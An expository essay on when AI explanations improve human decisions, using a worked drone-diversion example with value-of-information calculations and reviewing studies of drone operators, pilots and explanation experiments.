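Doctors can state a risk threshold without putting a number on the harm of a missed cancer. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than ten prostate biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. This doctor's threshold is a 10% risk. At that risk, there are nine men without a high-grade cancer for every man with one, so the threshold implies that missing such a cancer is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

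In their illustration, 10% of the men have a high-grade cancer. A further test detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. A positive result raises a man's risk to about 31%, and a negative one lowers it to about 7%. If the threshold for a biopsy is a 10% risk, the doctor would do one only after a positive result. But a patient with young children may worry more about cancer and have a threshold of 5%. He should have the biopsy even after a negative result, so the test is worth nothing to him. If his doctor skipped the biopsy because of a negative result, he would be worse off than without the test.

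### What the drone's reason is worth

The value of an explanation is the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it. Suppose the drone now gives a reason for each deviation. In 80% of cases the reason is a detour around an obstacle, and 1% of these drones have a serious fault. In the other 20% it is a power problem, and 16% of these drones have one. The overall rate is still 4%, but the operator can now land only the drones with power problems:

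$$0.8\times0.01\times100+0.2\times5=1.8$$

The explanation is worth 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 per deviation. All of this value comes from the power problems, where flying on has an expected loss of 16 and landing has a loss of 5. In a detour, she would have let the drone fly on anyway, so the explanation doesn't reduce her expected loss, even if she is glad to have it.

An explanation has value only if it changes what the user does, so the same message can be valuable or worthless depending on the costs. In the table, the cost of a crash stays at 100 while the cost of a landing varies.

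| Cost of landing | Loss without the reason | Loss with the reason | Value of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 (land every drone) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 (land every drone) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4 (land none) | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 4 (land none) | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4 (land none) | 4 | 0 |

The explanation's value peaks at 2.4 when a landing costs 4, where the operator would be undecided without it. When the cost of a landing is very low or very high, she should treat every deviation alike and can ignore the reason.

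Users also gain little from explanations when the system is always right, because they could simply follow it. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) reports an experiment with two versions of a simulated scouting robot, one that was always right and one with a faulty camera. With the faulty robot, better explanations were associated with better decisions.

### Soothing words, false reasons and reading time

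These figures assume that the operator responds correctly to the reason. Suppose the message calls a power problem a "routine power adjustment", and she lets half of those drones fly on. The expected loss is then

$$0.8\times1+0.1\times5+0.1\times16=2.9$$

The wording has cut the explanation's value from 2.2 to 1.1.

Now suppose that the stated reasons have nothing to do with the true causes. The software still reports a power problem in 20% of cases, but it picks them at random, so 4% of the drones in either group have a fault. If the operator believes the messages and lands those 20%, her expected loss is

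$$0.8\times4+0.2\times5=4.2$$

This is 0.2 worse than having no explanation. The damage is small because she had no better information to use. An operator who could already recognise every power problem from the battery gauge would have a loss of 1.8, and relying on the random messages instead would raise it by 2.4.

An ideal decision-maker would have noticed that the reasons were uninformative and ignored them. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't lower such a person's expected utility or, equivalently, raise their expected loss, but actual users don't have that guarantee. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists conditions for the theorem, including that the person's choice doesn't affect how likely each state of the world is.

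People can even be worse off with information that is true. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of AI advice into what it adds to the person's own knowledge and a penalty for using it badly. The paper concentrates on double counting, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent of evidence they have already used. Suppose a surgeon and an AI program are each estimating a patient's risk from an operation. 10% of similar patients have a serious complication, and a recent heart attack triples the odds, which raises the risk to 25%. Both estimates already include the heart attack. If the surgeon treats the program's estimate as new evidence and triples the odds again, she gets 50%. If she would operate at any risk below 40%, she then turns away a patient she should have operated on.

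In Amin and colleagues' model, a weak AI can make people worse off when its information partly overlaps with theirs, because they count the shared information twice. The model doesn't include explanations, but a list of the AI's reasons might reduce this double counting. If "recent heart attack" is on the list, a surgeon can see that the AI's estimate already includes it.

Reading an explanation also takes time. Suppose each second of the operator's attention adds 0.05 to the loss, because she is supervising other drones. A message that takes 12 seconds to read then reduces the explanation's value by 0.6, from 2.2 to 1.6. The words "power problem" take perhaps two seconds to read and lead to the same decision, for a net value of 2.1. The software could also show the long message only for power problems. The average loss from reading would then be 0.12, and the operator would lose no information,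 because she could infer a detour whenever no message appeared. Delay can also do direct harm. If a tenth of the drones with power problems crashed while she was reading, the expected loss would rise by 0.32.

In the 1990s, engineers at NASA's Mission Control had to decide what to do if a Space Shuttle engine failed during a critical burn. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, while stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. The engineers' screens were crowded with sensor readings. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) defines the value of revealing a reading as the improvement in the expected result when the engineer acts on it. That value is zero if the best action stays the same, and the net value also subtracts the harm from the time spent reading. The paper proposes using these measures to decide which readings to display or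 highlight.

For less expert users, Horvitz and Barry replaced the ideal engineer with a model of how a trainee would respond. Expert trainers built these models by removing from the full model the distinctions that trainees tend to miss. A designer could do the same for the drone's messages by estimating how many operators would land after reading "routine power adjustment". But the software has to work out the best action before it can determine whether a reading would change it. It could then just recommend that action, unless the person has information that the software lacks.

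### The ideal user as a benchmark

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this reasoning into a method for evaluating explanations. A researcher first has to specify the possible actions, the unknown state of the world, how good each action is in each state, and how the available information relates to the state. The benchmark is an ideal user who knows all these relationships, updates her beliefs correctly and always picks the best action. Guo and colleagues count utility instead of loss, so higher is better. With information *V*, the ideal user's expected result is

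$$R_V=\mathbb E_{v}\Big[\max_a\;\mathbb E_{s\mid v}\big[u(a,s)\big]\Big]$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action and *u* the utility. For each piece of information *v*, the user works out how likely each state is and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The formula averages this expected utility over everything she might learn, which gives the highest average utility anyone with the same information can achieve.

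Guo and colleagues prove that this ideal user gains nothing from the usual kind of explanation. Let *X* be the facts of the case, *Ŷ* the model's prediction and *Z* an explanation that software computes from the two. Then

$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat Y}$$

As in Chacha Chen and colleagues' proof about the alien who sorts news articles, *X* and *Ŷ* completely determine *Z*, so *Z* can't change the user's beliefs. Guo and colleagues add that if her beliefs don't change, neither does her best choice.

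The result applies to a feature-attribution chart for a surgeon who already has every input in the patient's record. If the chart helps her, it must be because she wasn't making full use of that record. The result doesn't apply to the drone operator, because she can't see all the drone's sensor readings. When the drone reports a power problem, she learns something new, so even an ideal user would benefit.

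Guo and colleagues describe two ways that can happen. The surgeon may get only a rough idea of the record, perhaps because it is long and she is in a hurry. A chart with the heart attack at the top then saves her from having to search for it. Or she may understand the case but choose badly under pressure, and the explanation may help her judge whether the prediction is right and how much weight to give it. Someone who knows nothing about the task or the model needs an explanation that gives direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

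The method then measures three values. To illustrate them with the drone example, suppose the drone's data distinguish only detours from power problems. Suppose also that without explanations, operators land half of the drones that have power problems, and with explanations they land three quarters.

| Value | What the researcher compares | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | An ideal user with no case data and one with all of it | 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 |
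| Complementary | An ideal user who knows only what people decided unaided and one with all the data | 2.9 − 1.8 = 1.1 |
| Behavioural | Actual users without and with the explanation | 2.9 − 2.35 = 0.55 |

Only the behavioural value requires an experiment with the explanation. The theoretical value is the same for every explanation, because it measures how much anyone could gain from telling cases apart. If it is close to zero, no explanation of individual cases is likely to help much, and the researcher can skip the trial. Here, by the complementary value, operators already capture half of the possible gain, and the explanation gives them half of the rest.

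Guo and colleagues apply the method to hospital records and chest X-rays, using an invented decision about whether to do a biopsy. The theoretical value was 0.12, about a quarter of what an ideal user could achieve without looking at the patient's data. They then measured how much LIME, SHAP and two kinds of similar case, by themselves, revealed about the disease. The similar cases revealed more than LIME or SHAP, but all revealed far less than the patient's data.

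Guo and colleagues also dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer. A note that a program does poorly on frail patients doesn't let a surgeon verify its answer for a particular patient, but it could still improve her decision by leading her to rely on her own knowledge.

### Two experiments measured again

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies in which people classified texts with help from an AI. One of these, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), tested whether people online could tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without help, participants were right 51.1% of the time, about as good as guessing. The AI alone was right 87% of the time. Participants reached 61.9% when they saw the AI's answer, 69.7% when they also saw two similar reviews, and 72.5% when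 the answer came with a heat map shading the influential words.

The other, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), asked people whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time, close to people's accuracy on their own. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw highlighted words supporting that answer, or words supporting both possible answers. An adaptive version highlighted words for both answers only when the AI was unsure, and in another version a person had chosen the highlights.

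The table gives the behavioural values that Guo and colleagues calculated, as changes in accuracy in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heat map | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random heat map | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Beer reviews | Words for the AI's answer | −1 (−2 to 0) |
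| Beer reviews | Words for both answers | −2 (−3 to −1) |
| Beer reviews | Adaptive | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Beer reviews | Highlights chosen by a person | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| Book reviews | All four versions | 0 to +1 |

Guo and colleagues explain the difference by what people already knew. Participants' unaided judgments about fake reviews contained only about a fifth of the theoretical value, which left a lot for an explanation to add. For the beer and book reviews, the explanations added almost no useful information to people's own judgments. They write that their method would have predicted the poor results before anyone ran the study. That is plausible, but they already knew the results, and a prediction made in advance would be better evidence.

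This account doesn't easily explain why a heat map that shaded random words produced about two thirds of the gain from the real one. Lai and Tan found that random shading also made people follow the AI more often. Because the AI was right 87% of the time and participants could do little better than guess, anything that made them follow it more often would raise their accuracy. Telling them that the AI was about 87% accurate, with no explanation, brought their accuracy to 74.6%, more than the similar reviews or the heat map did. Much of the explanations' measured value therefore seems to come from persuading people to follow the AI. Meaningless reasons hurt the drone operator because they led her to order pointless landings, but here they led people to follow an AI that was usually right.

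*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar result. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the AI's overall advice alone to 66.9% with more detailed advice and explanations. Participants were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They accepted more of both, which raised appropriate reliance because the AI was right in 75% of trials.

In the experiments that Guo and colleagues compared, there was also a difference in what people saw. Even without an explanation, those judging beer and book reviews could see the AI's confidence, while those in the hotel study saw only its answer. That difference alone may have left the explanations of the beer and book reviews with less to add.

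Guo and colleagues didn't test what happens when some mistakes are worse than others in either reanalysis. They scored both tasks by accuracy, so calling a genuine review fake counted the same as missing a fake one. Even their biopsy example uses a 50% threshold, which gives a missed disease and an unnecessary biopsy equal weight. Their method can weight mistakes differently, but they haven't yet shown with people that it picks better explanations for tasks where some mistakes are worse.

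The choice of score can change which system looks best. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) includes a case study in which missing a disease is counted as three times as bad as a false alarm. Two methods of choosing when to advise an expert led the expert to make more errors in total, because they favoured diagnosing the disease. The expected loss can still fall, because the additional errors are false alarms, which count for less.

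### When the probabilities or the costs are in doubt

The drone calculation treats the 16% fault rate for power problems as known. Suppose that rate comes from only 50 past cases, 8 of which were faults. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 7% to 29%, and the explanation could be worth anything from 0.4 to 3.2. The operator should still land every drone with a power problem, because even 7% is above her threshold of 5%.

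Iskandar's *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) recommends reporting such a range and, separately, the value to someone who follows a stated rule for acting under uncertainty. For example, a cautious operator might always choose the option with the best worst case. Without the reason, her worst case for flying on is a cost of 6.6, so she lands every drone at a cost of 5. With the reason, her worst case is 1.8, so the explanation is worth 3.2 to her. Iskandar shows that the value under a cautious rule can lie above the whole range. The choice of rule therefore needs its own justification. London and Mohseni also note that Good's guarantee can fail when a person has only a range of probabilities, so more information can leave even a careful reasoner worse off.

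Disagreement about costs is harder to resolve with data, because the company and a regulator could agree on every fact about the message and still disagree about whether it is worth showing. If the regulator puts the cost of a crash at 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Even a detour carries a 1% risk of a fault, so the regulator would want every drone to land and would see no value in the reason.

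Guo and colleagues suggest comparing explanations at every threshold. If one is at least as good as another at all of them, it is at least as good for everyone, however they weigh different mistakes. This test is useful when an explanation passes it. They also propose scoring an explanation by its worst result over all thresholds, but this is too strict. The drone's reason would score zero because it is worthless to anyone with a threshold below 1% or above 16%. Any other information that always leaves some doubt would also score zero.

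Using the range of thresholds that reasonable people hold makes more sense. Vickers and colleagues stop at a 20% risk for prostate biopsy because they consider it unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports what would happen to 1,000 patients at several thresholds from 5% to 30%. A hospital can then see whether a disagreement about how bad each kind of mistake is affects its choice of program.

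People sometimes disagree because they have described an option too broadly. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, a person can expect to gain by pausing to distinguish versions of an option and consider how much each matters. "Land immediately" could mean landing on a busy pavement or in an empty car park. If the operator can always choose a car park, and landing there means a loss of 2 instead of 5, she should land every drone when she doesn't have the AI's explanation. The explanation then reduces her expected loss by only 0.8, from 2 to 1.2, but the overall result is better than the 1.8 she could expect with an explanation before. Thirty seconds is too short for this reflection, so the company should do it before the flight.

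### Benefits that one decision does not show

An explanation that doesn't change the current decision may improve later ones. Suppose reading each of 30 detour messages costs the operator 0.6, or 18 in total. If she learns from them to spot a type of fault that the drone misreports, and this saves 0.9 per deviation, the savings equal the reading cost after 20 more deviations. In an experiment that measured only the first 30 decisions, the messages would look like a waste of time.

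If the aim is learning, people can study the explanations before the work begins. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) used tutorials with examples and explanations to train people for the fake hotel review task. Horvitz and Barry saw training as a promising use for their measure of how actual users respond. A drone operator could study past power problems between shifts, when reading doesn't delay a landing.

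Explanations also matter for accountability. After a crash, an investigator needs to know why the drone left its route, even if the reason made no difference to the operator. The same method can estimate what that explanation is worth if someone specifies the investigator's choices and their costs. The software can log the full reason without taking up the operator's time. An unfaithful reason could do more harm in an investigation than in flight, because the company might repair the wrong part in every drone it owns.

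Some reasons for requiring an explanation don't depend on whether it improves a decision. Bansal and colleagues list legal requirements among the purposes of explanations, and Lai and Tan value people's control over a decision separately from their accuracy. A patient whose surgeon declines to operate may have a right to know why, even if the explanation doesn't change the treatment. We can't determine whether the patient has this right by calculating expected loss, although the calculation can show how much loss giving the explanation would add.

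## Drones that explain themselves to remote operators

The operator who reads that her drone is diverting to Mill Lane is also supervising other drones, and for most of her shift she doesn't have to intervene. Planners expect too much drone traffic for people to fly every drone by hand. Zou (2025), in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, argues that people still have to supervise the software because it isn't completely reliable, and a failure near an airport could put a drone in the path of a crewed aircraft.

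*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes the operator's job in DroneResponse, a system for emergency searches. The operator's screen shows each drone on a map in its own colour, with live video at the side. The drones respond to four kinds of event by themselves. A drone that detects mist, rain or snow flies lower and slower so its camera can still pick out people. If it detects a person, it starts to follow them. It returns to its launch site if its battery runs low or it loses its signal, and it plans a new route if the old one crosses a no-fly zone. The operator can override any of these decisions, make a new plan, withdraw a drone's permission to act alone or take over the controls. The hard part is noticing when to step in, because most events don't require it.

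### Situation awareness

To notice it, she needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. In Mica Endsley's widely used definition from 1995, this has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Researchers first studied it in pilots, who had to keep track of increasingly automated aircraft. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (2022) matches each level to a kind of explanation, and the message about Mill Lane contains all three:

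| Level | What the explanation covers | In the message |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | What the system is doing | The flight is diverting to Mill Lane |
| Understanding | Why it is doing this | The headwind is 12 m/s, and the battery has 31% of the 35% needed |
| Projecting | What will happen next, or would happen otherwise | It will land in 4 minutes, and the sports field would carry a 2% risk |

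The operator also needs to know things that no account of the drone's behaviour contains, such as that a school is holding its sports day on the field, so she can understand the drone perfectly and still misjudge the situation. Researchers measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation, asking the operator what is going on, and comparing her answers with what was actually happening in it.

Jessie Chen and others at the US Army Research Laboratory applied the same three levels to agent transparency, meaning how much a software agent shows its operator about its actions, reasons and expected results. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues point out in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* that an operator may not need all three levels in this model. When time is short, the planned action and its likely result may be enough, and reading the reasons could cause a harmful delay.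 For the diversion, the operator could choose using only "Mill Lane, risk 0.1%; sports field, risk 2%". But without the wind and battery figures, she would have to take both percentages on trust.

### COGLE and explanations after the choice

COGLE (common ground learning and explanation), the Palo Alto Research Center's project for DARPA, tested whether explanations could teach people to judge drones for themselves. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes the project's simulation, in which drones deliver supplies to field units in the mountains. The user sees a mission and two AI-controlled drones, and has to decide which drone is better for the mission. The risks vary with the terrain, the mission's goals and each drone's decisions in flight.

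Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, who also worked on COGLE, describe a related simulation in more detail in *Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A fixed-wing drone has to find lost hikers and drop food, water, first-aid supplies or a radio near them. It can't stop in the air or turn sharply. Whether a package survives depends on the ground below, and the height of the drop affects how it falls. A route that looks short on the map can therefore be poor if it brings the drone over the hiker too high or above ground that would damage the package.

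COGLE gave three kinds of explanation. Suppose two drones could take a package of water to a hiker below a ridge. A "What" explanation compares their plans in words: drone A will fly around the ridge and drop the package from a low height, while drone B will fly over the ridge and drop it from high up. A "Why" explanation gives the strengths and weaknesses behind the plans, for example that drone B can't descend fast enough after crossing a ridge. A "Where" explanation marks risks on the map, such as trees that might catch the package.

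The "What" and "Where" explanations come from the plans and the map, but the "Why" explanation requires knowing what each drone can do. Stefik and colleagues learned this from counterfactual experiments. In the invented mission, the developers could remove the ridge and run drone B again. If it then dropped the package from a low height, the ridge was the reason for the high drop. Repeating this with other obstacles would show whether drone B has trouble with ridges or with anything tall.

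Somers and colleagues had another way to find weaknesses in software. They recorded its past decisions, then predicted its decision in a new case from a weighted average of the old ones. In the simplest version,

$$V=\sum_i P_i v_i,\qquad S_k=\frac{\partial V}{\partial f_k}$$

Here *v_i* is what the software did in past case *i*, and the weight *P_i* is larger when that case resembles the new one. The salience of feature *k*, *S_k*, measures how much the prediction would change if that feature changed slightly.

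The researchers tested this on a drone-loading program with three deliberate faults. It always loaded food, always loaded a radio and never loaded water, whatever the hiker needed. For a hiker who needed everything except water, the method predicted that the program would load food and a radio but no water, which was the right load. The fault was visible in the salience figures for water, which were zero, meaning that none of the hiker's needs affected whether the program loaded it. An operator who saw only the correctly loaded drone would have had no warning that the program would also leave out water for a hiker who needed it.

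In COGLE's user study, participants chose a drone before they saw the explanation, so it could only help them choose better on later missions. Stefik and colleagues found that the explanations had only a small effect on participants' ability to pick the better drone by themselves. Participants did not learn to weigh the many factors in a complicated mission as well as the AI pilots did.

The number of possible combinations makes this result less surprising. If success depended on five kinds of ground, four drop heights and three directions of approach, there would be 60 combinations, and explanations for 20 missions would cover at most a third of them. Two drones with different weaknesses would double what there is to learn. A general rule such as "drone B is bad at ridges" helps, but the user can't work out from it whether a ridge matters more than a risky drop into trees.

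Stefik and colleagues concluded afterwards that explanations would be more useful before the decision on tasks like this. The user would then only have to judge the mission on the screen, with the relevant risks marked on the map, and wouldn't have to remember anything for later. The suggestion is reasonable, but they reached it by reflecting on a disappointing result and didn't compare the two timings. The publications listed on the project's website, *COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation)*, include no later test of it.

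The change would also bring a new risk, because an explanation given before the choice, unlike one given afterwards, could persuade the user to accept a bad plan.

### Reasons before the choice

In an experiment at NASA, Sadler and colleagues studied what happens when operators get reasons before they decide. Twelve airline pilots, eleven of them with more than 10,000 hours of flight experience, played a future type of ground operator who finds new destinations for aircraft that can't land where planned. In each of six scenarios, a pilot had to divert six aircraft under time pressure. A program recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft, based on the weather, the terrain, the runway and the people living under the approach.

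In two scenarios, the program gave only its recommendation and basic facts about the runway. In two others, it added the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt, such as 55%. In the remaining two, it also gave the reasons for that figure. The best available chance was at least 80% for half of the aircraft and between 40 and 65% for the other half. The pilots could look up all the underlying information in every scenario.

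With only a recommendation, pilots checked the airport's weather or landing charts 62 to 65% of the time. With the chance of success, or the chance and the reasons, they checked only 28 to 44% of the time. They also looked at alternatives less often, but only when the program reported a low risk:

| Pilots who looked at other options | Recommendation only | With chance of success | With chance and reasons |
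|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

The last two columns are almost the same. Pilots could see from the percentage which aircraft needed more attention, and adding written reasons made no further difference to where they looked. The reasons may still have affected how pilots felt, because their trust was highest when they had them. Li and Steyvers similarly found that a good confidence score can provide much of the benefit people expect from an explanation.

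The pilots followed the program's recommendation between 73 and 95% of the time. Transparency had no significant effect on agreement in the test by Sadler and colleagues, although they write in their summary that agreement rose with it. Pilots did reject more recommendations for high-risk aircraft, even though the program had found no better option, perhaps because a 55% chance of landing made them think there must be a better runway.

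Every recommendation in the experiment was the best one by the program's own calculation, so the experiment can't show whether the pilots were right to check less. Suppose that in real use, five recommendations in 100 relied on an outdated weather report, and that pilots who checked always noticed. Pilots who checked 63% of the time would miss about 1.9 of the five, and those who checked 36% of the time would miss 3.2. Whether the time saved is worth 1.3 more bad diversions depends on how valuable that time is and how much harm a bad diversion does, which can be weighed with the same kind of calculation used to value the drone's reason.

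Experiments are more informative when the software is sometimes wrong. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) studied how an agent's transparency affected the performance, trust and workload of people playing the operator of several kinds of unmanned vehicle. The US Army Research Laboratory ran a series of such experiments in a military project called IMPACT. According to Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, the laboratory's researchers concluded that operators were better at accepting the agent's correct plans and rejecting its incorrect ones when the agent was more transparent.

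That is appropriate reliance, and it supports the suggestion that reasons should come before the choice. However, a military operator choosing between plans has a different task from someone comparing two drones in the mountains.

### When several drones report at once

The diversion message takes about 12 seconds to read, and a second drone may send its own message during that time. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied this problem using recordings of simulated searches. They first showed an early design to 26 students who knew how to operate drones. When events happened at the same time, 83% of the students could not understand or check all of them.

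The researchers then cut the explanations down. A short label beside each drone on the map showed an event and the drone's response, such as detecting mist and flying lower and slower. A larger box with video images appeared only when the drone's software had low confidence in its decision. For emergencies, they added a blinking controller symbol and the words "Needs Human Control".

They tested the new design on 78 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each watched one of five recordings, and on seven drone pilots, developers and researchers, who watched all five. Each recording lasted around 90 seconds. In three of them, two drones reported events at the same time. Two of these three included a false report of mist, one with short explanations and the other with detailed ones. Among the online participants, 64% understood both drones' actions with the short explanations, compared with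 48% with the detailed ones.

The gap fits the students' complaints, but it is weak evidence by itself. With an average of about 16 people per recording, a difference of 16 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Participants' comments support the explanation that they ran out of time. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast, and some said they managed to read about only one drone.

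Participants could understand what a drone was doing without noticing that it was wrong. In the recording with short explanations, six of the seven experts knew what both drones were doing, but only two noticed that one of them was responding to mist that didn't exist. In another recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and started to follow it, and five of the seven experts believed there was a person. Among the online participants, 87.5% knew what the drone was doing, but on average they answered only 23% of the questions about the true situation correctly, compared with 62.5% for a recording in which a single drone correctly reported mist.

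The drone's video was on the screen in all these cases. When there was only one event, more than 80% of the online participants looked at the video or said they wanted to. In the two recordings where one of two drones reported mist that wasn't there, only about 20% looked at both drones' videos. Looking did not always help, because some people found objects hard to recognise. Most of these complaints came from people who had watched the drone follow the object it took for a person. If the operator can't tell whether the picture shows a person, an explanation containing the same picture won't let her verify the answer.

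Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more willing to accept a drone's mistakes, but their experiment can't establish this because every recording included some explanation. People might have believed there was mist just as readily if the drone had slowed down without explanation. The results do show that explanations like these didn't stop even experienced people from believing a false report.

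The rule for choosing between short and long explanations gives the operator less detail when the software is confident. This saves her time if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. But in the recording with short explanations, the software was confident and wrong about the mist, so viewers got the least help in finding the mistake. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend also considering how much damage a mistaken action would do. Flying slowly through clear air wastes a little time, but a drone that follows the wrong object stops searching for the missing person, who may be somewhere else.

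A direct request for help worked much better. In one recording, a drone failed to return to its launch site and requested human control to prevent a crash. Six of the seven experts noticed and said they would have taken over. The message specified what to do, so they did not have to judge whether the drone had perceived its surroundings correctly. However, a drone can send such a message only when its software has detected the fault, and the software had not detected that the mist was imaginary.

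Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest limiting an explanation to four pieces of information, because participants could correctly report about four details after watching. That figure measures what people remembered, and an operator can use a number on her screen without memorising it. Still, the message about Mill Lane contains about ten pieces of information, which is too many if another drone needs attention. A version with four might be:

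> Diverting to Mill Lane. Battery too low for customer's address. Sports field possible for 30 s. Forced-landing risk there 20 times higher.

This takes perhaps seven seconds to read. It omits the wind speed, the battery figures and the arrival times, so the operator can choose quickly but check very little. The same two researchers had tried explanations on request in earlier work with firefighters. In *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (2020), a drone described its current strategy and permissions when someone asked. For DroneResponse they chose to show explanations automatically, because the missions leave little time for questions. The software could combine the two approaches by showing the short warning automatically and keeping the details one click away.

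### How much of the route planner to show

The details shown after a click could include how the software found its route. In a December 2025 dissertation from Delft University of Technology, Zou calls this engineering transparency. Operational transparency shows what the drones are doing, what they are trying to achieve and how they affect the traffic around them. The plan comparisons that answer an operator's "why not?" show only the finished plans and their costs, so they leave out most of the search.

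Zou studied two families of route planner. A graph-based planner turns the map into points joined by possible paths. A*, the best-known example, repeatedly extends its search from the point *n* with the lowest value of

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where *g* is the cost of reaching the point and *h* is an estimate of the cost from there to the destination. A sampling-based planner instead picks random points in the airspace and grows a tree of safe paths towards them until one reaches the destination.

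Zou divided the information about a planner's search into six levels of transparency and tested how well people understood the planner at each level. Understanding generally improved as the level rose, but the additional information could leave people more confused when the planner did something unexpected and the information didn't clearly explain it. People who didn't know the planner often needed the highest level to make sense of its behaviour.

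This is awkward for designers, because an intermediate level may give an operator more to read without answering her question. Suppose A* searches a long detour to the north before choosing a route to the south. An operator who sees only the points it searched may wonder why the route doesn't go north. She also needs the costs to see that the northern route looked promising until it met a no-fly zone. If there is no time to show her the costs, it may be better not to show her the search.

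Sampling-based planners seemed easier to understand, even though their random choices make them harder to predict. People can easily understand the idea of trying paths in many directions and keeping those that work. However, Zou found that extracting every search tree to display the whole search while the planner was running could slow it down significantly, and recommends recording only the necessary data at first and building the display afterwards.

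Zou next asked air traffic controllers and drone experts which of 20 kinds of information they would want when supervising traffic. They considered operational information more useful in normal conditions, but information about the routing software's inner workings became more valuable to them when the software failed.

A further experiment put operators in moving traffic with limited time. The most useful information was the closest point of approach, which is how near a drone and a crewed aircraft will come to each other if both continue as they are. If *r* is the position of the aircraft relative to the drone and *v* is its relative velocity, the time and distance are

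$$t^*=-\frac{r\cdot v}{|v|^2},\qquad d^*=|r+v\,t^*|$$

For example, if a helicopter is 3,000 metres east and 400 metres north of a drone, and the east-west distance between them is shrinking by 60 metres per second, they will pass 400 metres apart in 50 seconds. This prediction directly gives the operator the third level of situation awareness. It shows her whether she has to act, though it doesn't explain how the software chose the route.

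When the routing software failed, operators also wanted to know which constraints had changed and what the planner had tried, so that they could work out how to intervene. Operators now had to plan the route themselves, and the search tree of a sampling-based planner could help because it showed where the planner had found free airspace, which gave them the start of a solution.

Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly distinguishes between what engineers and operators need. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes EASA's 2024 concept paper, which uses the term operational explainability and requires that users receive clear, relevant and reliable information about how an AI system reaches its conclusions. The concept paper also treats the level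 of detail and the time needed to get an explanation as part of the design. The guidance covers machine learning in aviation generally, so it doesn't specify what a drone must report when it flies beyond its pilot's sight.

Venditti and colleagues applied this guidance to a program that suggests the order of take-offs and landings to controllers in the tower at Alicante airport in Spain. They set a reading time for each level of detail:

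| Level | What the controller sees | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An overview of expected traffic | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new order and the main reason for a change | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data that led to the change | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes, after the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

Controllers told the designers that at busy times they would need only a recommendation and a brief explanation, and that they could look at the details when traffic was light. By this standard, the 12-second message about Mill Lane is slightly too long for the second level. Its wind and battery figures would belong on the third level, which the operator could open if she doubted the diversion.

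At the second level, the explanation for an aircraft's place in the order is the phrase "Expected time to use the runway", followed by a time. This time is an output of the program, not a reason for the aircraft's place. An experienced controller may be able to tell from the time whether the order makes sense, since controllers already estimate taxi and landing times themselves. A less experienced one might not notice that the estimate was wrong. The controllers had tried only simple prototypes when Venditti and colleagues wrote the paper, so it reports what the controllers wanted, not whether the explanations improved their decisions.

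### Asking the person on the ground

Sometimes the remote operator can't judge a landing site, however well the drone explains itself, because the camera may not show a washing line or a dog behind a hedge. The person waiting for the parcel can see them. *Thumbs up or Pointing?* (Lingam, Woziwodzki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recipients would be willing to help. Twelve people stood outdoors wearing headsets that showed a virtual delivery drone hovering seven metres away. The drone used lights and sounds to signal uncertainty about where to land. It then left without delivering, asked the person to approve or reject a landing spot with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or asked them to point to a safe spot.

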